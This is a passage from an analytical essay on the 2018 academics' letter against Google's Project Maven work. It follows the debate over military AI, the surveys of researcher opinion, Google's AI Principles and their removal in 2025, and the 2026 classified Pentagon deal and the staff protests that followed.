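Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who wrote a book on autonomous weapons, offered a milder criticism just after more than 2,400 AI researchers pledged not to build such weapons. He told Knight (2018), in *Why AI researchers shouldn’t turn their backs on the military*, that opting out would not be enough to bring about change. He said researchers should also explain their concerns to officers and policymakers and help them understand what AI systems can't do.

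American defence leaders said they wanted humans to stay responsible for decisions to kill, and Scharre believed them. But in his view, nobody had worked out how to turn that broad commitment into engineering guidance on which weapons to allow, and doing so takes people who know the technology.

Much of this is compatible with the letter. Suchman, Asaro and ICRAC were already making their case to diplomats, and a researcher can brief a general on the failings of image classifiers even if her employer doesn't sell them to the military. The disagreement is about whether outsiders have enough influence. A supplier sees how the system behaves, while the Pentagon has withheld even the documents about Google's role in Maven from outsiders.

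A supplier's influence has limits too. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic, whose models the military was already using on classified work, refused a contract allowing their use for "any lawful purpose". Shanahan wrote that he was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google in 2018 and called its conditions reasonable, according to Fortune (2026). So engagement did earn it sympathy from the man who had run Maven, but the Pentagon still labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products.

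### Duty to a democracy

The strongest objection to the academics' idea that a company has equal duties everywhere is that Google is an American company. American courts protect its property, and American forces protect the country it operates from. China and Russia are building military AI, and neither will let its engineers revolt openly. If companies in democratic countries abstain, states that do not permit abstention will gain an advantage and set the norms for how armies use the technology. Josh Marcuse, who directed the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, made the military case at the June conference, where Defense One quoted him as not wanting to bring "a dumb weapon" to a smart battlefield.

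Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence start-up Anduril, and his colleague Trae Stephens argued in The Washington Post that tech companies that want peace should stand with the American military. Luckey also said he had no hope that international rules would stop Russia from building weapons that fire without human intervention. The Intercept's *Defense Tech Startup Founded by Trump’s Most Prominent Silicon Valley Supporters Wins* (2019) notes that the column didn't mention Anduril's own work on Maven, which was beginning as the piece went to print. The omission is embarrassing, but it doesn't invalidate their argument for supporting the military.

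Work also accused Google of inconsistency because it had opened an AI research centre in China, where, he said, the military would use anything the centre produced. He gave no evidence for this sweeping claim. The accusation is still awkward for the academics. By their own principle, helping China's military would be just as wrong as helping America's, but their letter doesn't mention the centre.

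Suchman later answered the argument about rivals by rejecting the idea that an AI arms race is inevitable, and she wanted to redirect the investment to diplomacy and social justice. Maven's early deployments also support her side, because they targeted militants in places like Somalia, in conflicts that had little to do with China or Russia. But Work's founding memo had cited "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", so the Pentagon had a larger purpose from the start. The academics' only answer to the problem of rivals was a treaty. They didn't say what a democracy should do if its rivals refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. Kraus notes that after more than a decade of talks at the United Nations, governments had not even agreed on a definition of autonomy.

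### When another company does the work

Within days of the letter, Business Insider raised the practical objection that if Google left, a rival would probably do the work and take the fees. That is roughly what happened, though the handover was messier than that.

Anduril started on Maven in 2018, before Google's contract had run out, but was building a different product, a virtual-reality view of the battlefield for soldiers. Palantir took on the interface, and in December 2019 The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* reported that it had replaced Google. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, wouldn't confirm this but said that if it were true he would be "very proud", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp defends his company’s relationship with government agencies*.

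Kraus writes that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, after which another company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. The company was probably Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up. GeekWire reports that Apple ended Xnor.ai's involvement in Maven after acquiring it.

Google's refusal seems to have caused some delay and disruption, though how much is hard to say. One member of the Maven team thought it was a great deal. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians, and he wrote that they would have been alive if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Kraus reports the claim without endorsing it. The claim is true only if Google's exit caused the delay and the software would have corrected the mistake, and nobody has shown either.

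His complaint does bring out a tension between two of the objections, that another company could do the work just as well and that Google's refusal led to more deaths. The refusal could have led to more deaths only if Google was hard to replace, and in that case refusing had real effects on what the military could do. A critic can hold weaker versions of both by arguing that the replacements needed a year or two to catch up, but then the harm and the benefit of refusing are both modest.

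Refusal can also backfire, as when Google's departure helped to strengthen Palantir, a competitor with far fewer doubts about the work. Palantir's business with the Pentagon had appeared to be winding down, but one Maven veteran told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

More refusals by other companies would have changed the calculation. Robert Work feared this, saying he hoped Google was not "a canary in the coal mine". Apple's exit was the closest to a second case, though its motive is unclear. By 2026 the pressure was to accept military work. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that had accepted "any lawful purpose" terms, which let Google defend its own new Pentagon deal by pointing out that it was not alone.

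None of this settles whether Google was complicit. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, someone keener will take it and advance the research faster. Williams thought it a mistake to decide such cases only by adding up consequences, because each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. The academics made this kind of claim when they wrote that Maven made Google "implicated" in targeted killing. A company that leaves to avoid taking part can achieve that aim even if a rival immediately replaces it.

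By this standard, Google's exit was incomplete. In an email that The Intercept (2019) obtained, Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that an unnamed company would take over the image-recognition work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

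## How the letter was received and what Google did

Reporters mostly covered the academics' letter alongside the news of Google employees resigning, since both came out on 14 May 2018. Google seems never to have replied publicly to the academics. On 1 June, it told staff that it would not renew the Maven contract, but it declined to comment on the decision, according to The Intercept.

Most of the early support came from groups that already wanted the same things. The Future of Life Institute published Suchman's comments on the letter. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots cited the letter when it called on Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to endorse a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Google, other companies must endorse ban* recounts that the campaign had written to the heads of Google and Alphabet on 12 March, two months before the academics did. Google replied in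 April, also before the academics' letter, with a statement defending Maven. In June its staff sent the campaign the company's new AI Principles and thanked it for its input, though the thanks may have been mere politeness.

At Stanford, an activist group asked students to pledge to refuse interviews with Google until it left Maven completely and promised to do no more military work. The pledge had 52 signatures on the evening of 5 June, not all from Stanford students, according to The Stanford Daily's *Amid drone program controversy, students boycott Google internships* (2018). It was too small and too late to have affected the decision on Maven, which Google had announced four days earlier. The students also demanded that Google keep personal data out of military applications. They probably took this demand from the academics' letter, since the employee letter didn't include it.

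### Whether the letter influenced Google

The best evidence that the letter mattered comes from a Google employee, known by the pseudonym Kim, who helped lead the protest. After Google's announcement, Kim told the writer Ben Tarnoff that the letter had "a massive effect" because the scholars gave the protest credibility. Kim also said it had put "a ton of pressure" on Fei-Fei Li, who was a Stanford professor as well as a Google executive. This is plausible because some of Li's Stanford colleagues signed the letter. The Stanford Daily counted 20 signatories with Stanford ties, including several computer science professors.

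But Kim didn't explain how they knew about the pressure on Li, and an organiser who hoped to keep working with ICRAC had reason to give it generous credit. Kim's account of late May also doesn't fit well with the letter having had a massive effect. Some protesters were becoming demoralised because they saw little progress, and Google's decision came as "a huge surprise". The letter may have influenced executives without the organisers seeing it, but then Kim was poorly placed to judge its effect.

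Google was also under considerable pressure from other sources. The employee letter had collected a thousand signatures in less than a day, long before the academics became involved. In April, Defense One reported that Maven was a pilot for further work with the Pentagon. Kim said Maven was also part of Google's push to win JEDI, a $10 billion military cloud-computing contract. Kim thought that exposing what staff regarded as executives' lies about the project hurt management as much as anything else the protesters did.

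Google's announcement came 18 days after the letter, so the letter could have influenced the decision, but the timing is little evidence that it did. On timing alone, the leaked emails are a more likely influence, because The Intercept published them only the day before the announcement. It is also unclear when the executives made the decision. On 8 May, Pichai was already telling software developers that advances in AI had to be "navigated carefully and deliberately" (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). Gizmodo reported that Diane Greene told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company, but that backlash could include the employees, the press and the academics.

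Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, attributes the successes of AI researchers' activism to their coherent shared culture and the bargaining power their scarce skills give them. His summary of the Maven affair mentions the employee letter but not the academics' letter. This is consistent with his point about bargaining power, since Google could not easily replace its engineers, while most of the academics had no labor to withdraw from the company. Belfield also thinks Google is more sensitive to public opinion than a company like Palantir because it depends on the public using its products.

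Belfield's other explanation allows the academics a larger role. He treats AI researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their subject and want similar policies. Such a network is more persuasive when it is credible and united, and Kim said the letter supplied credibility. But Belfield applied existing theories to a handful of cases, so his paper can't measure how much any one letter contributed.

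Outside opinion alone seems to have had little influence. Kim recalled that a New York Times opinion piece urging Google to continue with Maven for the sake of American security "completely fell flat" inside the company, even among people who didn't want to cancel the contract. They thought the writer didn't understand that Google was an international company. The academics were telling many employees what they already believed. Google would probably have left Maven even without their letter, which at most made it harder to dismiss the protesters as people who didn't understand the technology.

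### How far the signatories spoke for their field

The signatories were self-selected, and many were not computer scientists. The survey by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, is a better guide to opinion among machine-learning researchers. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, the team emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the survey. In it, 59% supported Google's decision not to renew the Maven contract and 9% opposed it.

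A survey of American AI professionals the following spring seems to suggest otherwise. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) asked respondents how they felt about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department, and reported the results in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Of the 140 who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and just under a quarter negative.

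The two results are compatible because the questions were different. Someone might accept Pentagon money for disaster relief and still be glad that Google had stopped analysing drone video. CSET's respondents were more willing to work on humanitarian projects than on battlefield ones. Zhang and colleagues found similar distinctions. Among their respondents, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics.

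The surveys also reached different people. Zhang and colleagues had respondents from many countries, and academics were more likely to reply than researchers in industry. CSET emailed about 4,000 employees of AI companies in American cities between March and May 2020 and got 160 responses, a rate of 4%. The 38% is based on 140 answers, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points even if the people who replied were typical, and with so few replies we can't be sure they were.

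A larger survey by the RAND Corporation in 2021 got similar results to CSET's. CSET later compared the two and reported that most of the 1,178 software engineers who responded to RAND were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. RAND's response rate was even lower than CSET's, at 1.1%. A more recent poll of American voters, which Rocco reported for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in 2026, found that 75% wanted meaningful human judgement in decisions to use lethal force.

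Most machine-learning researchers probably agreed with the academics about Maven and autonomous weapons, but probably not with their demand that Google develop no military technology at all. Respondents to Zhang and colleagues' survey were, on average, slightly in favour of researchers working on military logistics.

### The end of the contract and the AI Principles

The academics had asked Google to terminate its Maven contract. Google let it expire instead, and The Intercept reported that work would continue through March 2019. Kim wanted Google to cancel the contract at once and admit a mistake, but Google did neither. At first, it also made no promise about other military AI contracts.

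On 7 June 2018 Google published its AI Principles. The applications it said it would not pursue included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Pichai also wrote that Google would continue working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. These commitments were much less than the academics wanted, but close to what the surveys later found researchers would accept.

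The Principles did not clearly exclude Maven. By Google's account, the software's main purpose was to help analysts, and it did not "directly" facilitate injury because people stood between it and any strike. Google had kept for itself the decision about whether that interpretation was right.

Asaro called the pledge on weapons "really strong", but he told Business Insider that the surveillance clause left too much room for interpretation. Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* quotes him asking, "Who and what dictates the norm?" Countries disagree about espionage and even about drone surveillance, so a promise to respect international norms may rule out very little. Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* reports that he also said how Google applied the principles would matter more than the statement itself.

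Google's first big decision after publishing its AI Principles was encouraging for the academics. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, saying it could not be sure that the work would fit the Principles. It also said that it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the Principles may not have been decisive. By December 2022 Google had won a share of JEDI's successor, a $9 billion cloud contract that it split with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

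Google did not specifically answer the academics' demand about personal data. The Principles included general commitments on privacy, but no promise to keep users' data away from armed forces. Asaro nonetheless thought that concern about data had helped to end the Maven contract. In Stanford CIS's *Google pledges not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, he describes Google as very aware of its public image and wanting people to "trust them with their data". This is a reasonable guess about Google's motives, but he offered no inside evidence for it.

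### The treaty on autonomous weapons

The academics also wanted Google to join calls for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. DeepMind, the London AI lab that Google bought in 2014, had told a British parliamentary committee in 2016 that it supported an international ban. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had signed the researchers' 2015 open letter, as had Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI. In July 2018 DeepMind and its founders also signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge not to help develop or use lethal autonomous weapons. Google as a whole did not sign the pledge and has not publicly backed a treaty.

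Governments have made slow progress towards a treaty on autonomous weapons. Castelino reported that after government experts met in Geneva in April 2018, 26 countries supported a ban, while France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on new international law. More than 120 countries have since come to favour a binding agreement, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set 2026 as the target for concluding one. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a few military powers can block an agreement.

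### Google removes the pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue. Love, Solon and Alba asked about the change for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025), and a spokesperson sent them a blog post that Google had published the same day. In the post, Hassabis and his co-author cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, "guided by core values like freedom, equality" and respect for human rights. They also called on companies and governments with these values to work together on AI that supports national security.

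Google was now making essentially the same argument that Work and other defenders of Maven had made in 2018. Its post didn't mention the old promises or explain why Google had dropped them, according to AFP's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025).

In place of the list, Google promised human oversight and due diligence to align its work with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* called this reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, because staff can still cite the new wording against a project that plainly breaks the law. But Human Rights Watch (2025) was right that the old prohibitions were gone. An employee who objected to a weapons contract in 2025 would have had to argue that it violated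 human rights, whereas a year earlier they could have cited a published rule against it.

Stop Killer Robots said Google's reversal should push political leaders to regulate AI in weapons through international law. The reversal makes the academics' demand for a treaty look wiser, since Google was free to drop its own pledge at any time.

### The classified agreement of April 2026

By March 2026 Google had supplied the Pentagon's three million workers with AI agents based on Gemini, its main AI model, for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings and building budgets. It was also negotiating over classified work. On 27 April more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse the classified work.

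In 2026, the employees mainly argued that Google could not see what users asked its models on classified networks, or what they did with the answers, because the military keeps those networks separate from the public internet. They concluded that refusing all classified work was the only way to guarantee that Google was not associated with harms such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The academics had raised a similar concern in 2018, when they complained that the public knew too little about Maven.

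Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Common Dreams, summarising other outlets' reporting, wrote that the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful purpose" and that Google has no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. The agreement states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control.

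Experts told Nolan that these limits place no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said that if a technical safeguard blocks something lawful that the government wants to do, Google has to remove it. The limit on autonomous weapons also adds little to the Pentagon's existing policy, which has similar wording. Google's defenders can answer that the law still binds the military. A DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal conceded that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone, but he was more worried about the precedent for future systems.

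The limit on surveillance covers only *domestic* surveillance, so it does not protect people outside the United States. The academics had argued that Google owed the same duties to its users in every country. There is no public evidence that the agreement gives the Pentagon access to Google users' data. Google is providing access to its models, which the Pentagon can use on its own data. But legal experts told Nolan that the government can already buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI. The kind of surveillance the academics feared is therefore possible without Google's records.

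Asaro took up the same problem earlier in 2026, when the Pentagon argued with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official had complained that Anthropic's restrictions left a considerable grey area. Asaro told Scientific American that the generous reading was that surveillance really had become impossible to define, and the pessimistic one was that officials wanted to use AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and "don't want to say that". He was not discussing Google, but his 2018 question about who sets the norm also applies to Google's contract.

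### Why the staff had less power in 2026

The letter to Pichai eventually drew about a thousand signatures, roughly a quarter of the number in 2018. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, thought layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining power. She also said Google had closed its internal social network and many of its mailing lists after Maven. The 2018 protest had started with a post on that network, and the organisers had used an email list to keep signatories informed.

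Belfield had warned in 2020 that researchers would lose influence if the supply of talent caught up with demand. That may be part of the explanation, but Google also had more to lose than in 2018. Maven was a small contract that Google could easily give up, while the military AI market is now worth tens of billions of dollars and the Pentagon has shown with Anthropic that it will punish a company for refusing its terms.

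*'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director resigned in June. In October, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had first worked there on AI for electrical grids, quit over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the classified deal, using sick leave and holiday. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned the same month because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for military work. Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI Principles and protects staff from retaliation when they raise concerns, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report.

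DeepMind's British staff have tried to organise more permanently, launching a bid for a union in May (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body. On 12 November the unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. If the unions succeed, about 1,000 employees would qualify for membership, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026).

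Even then, the staff would not necessarily have a say over military contracts. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reports that the recognition Google refused in May covered bargaining over "pay, hours and holiday". A recognised union could organise opposition to a Pentagon deal more easily than the 2018 protesters could, but Google would have no duty to negotiate with the union about whether to sign the deal.
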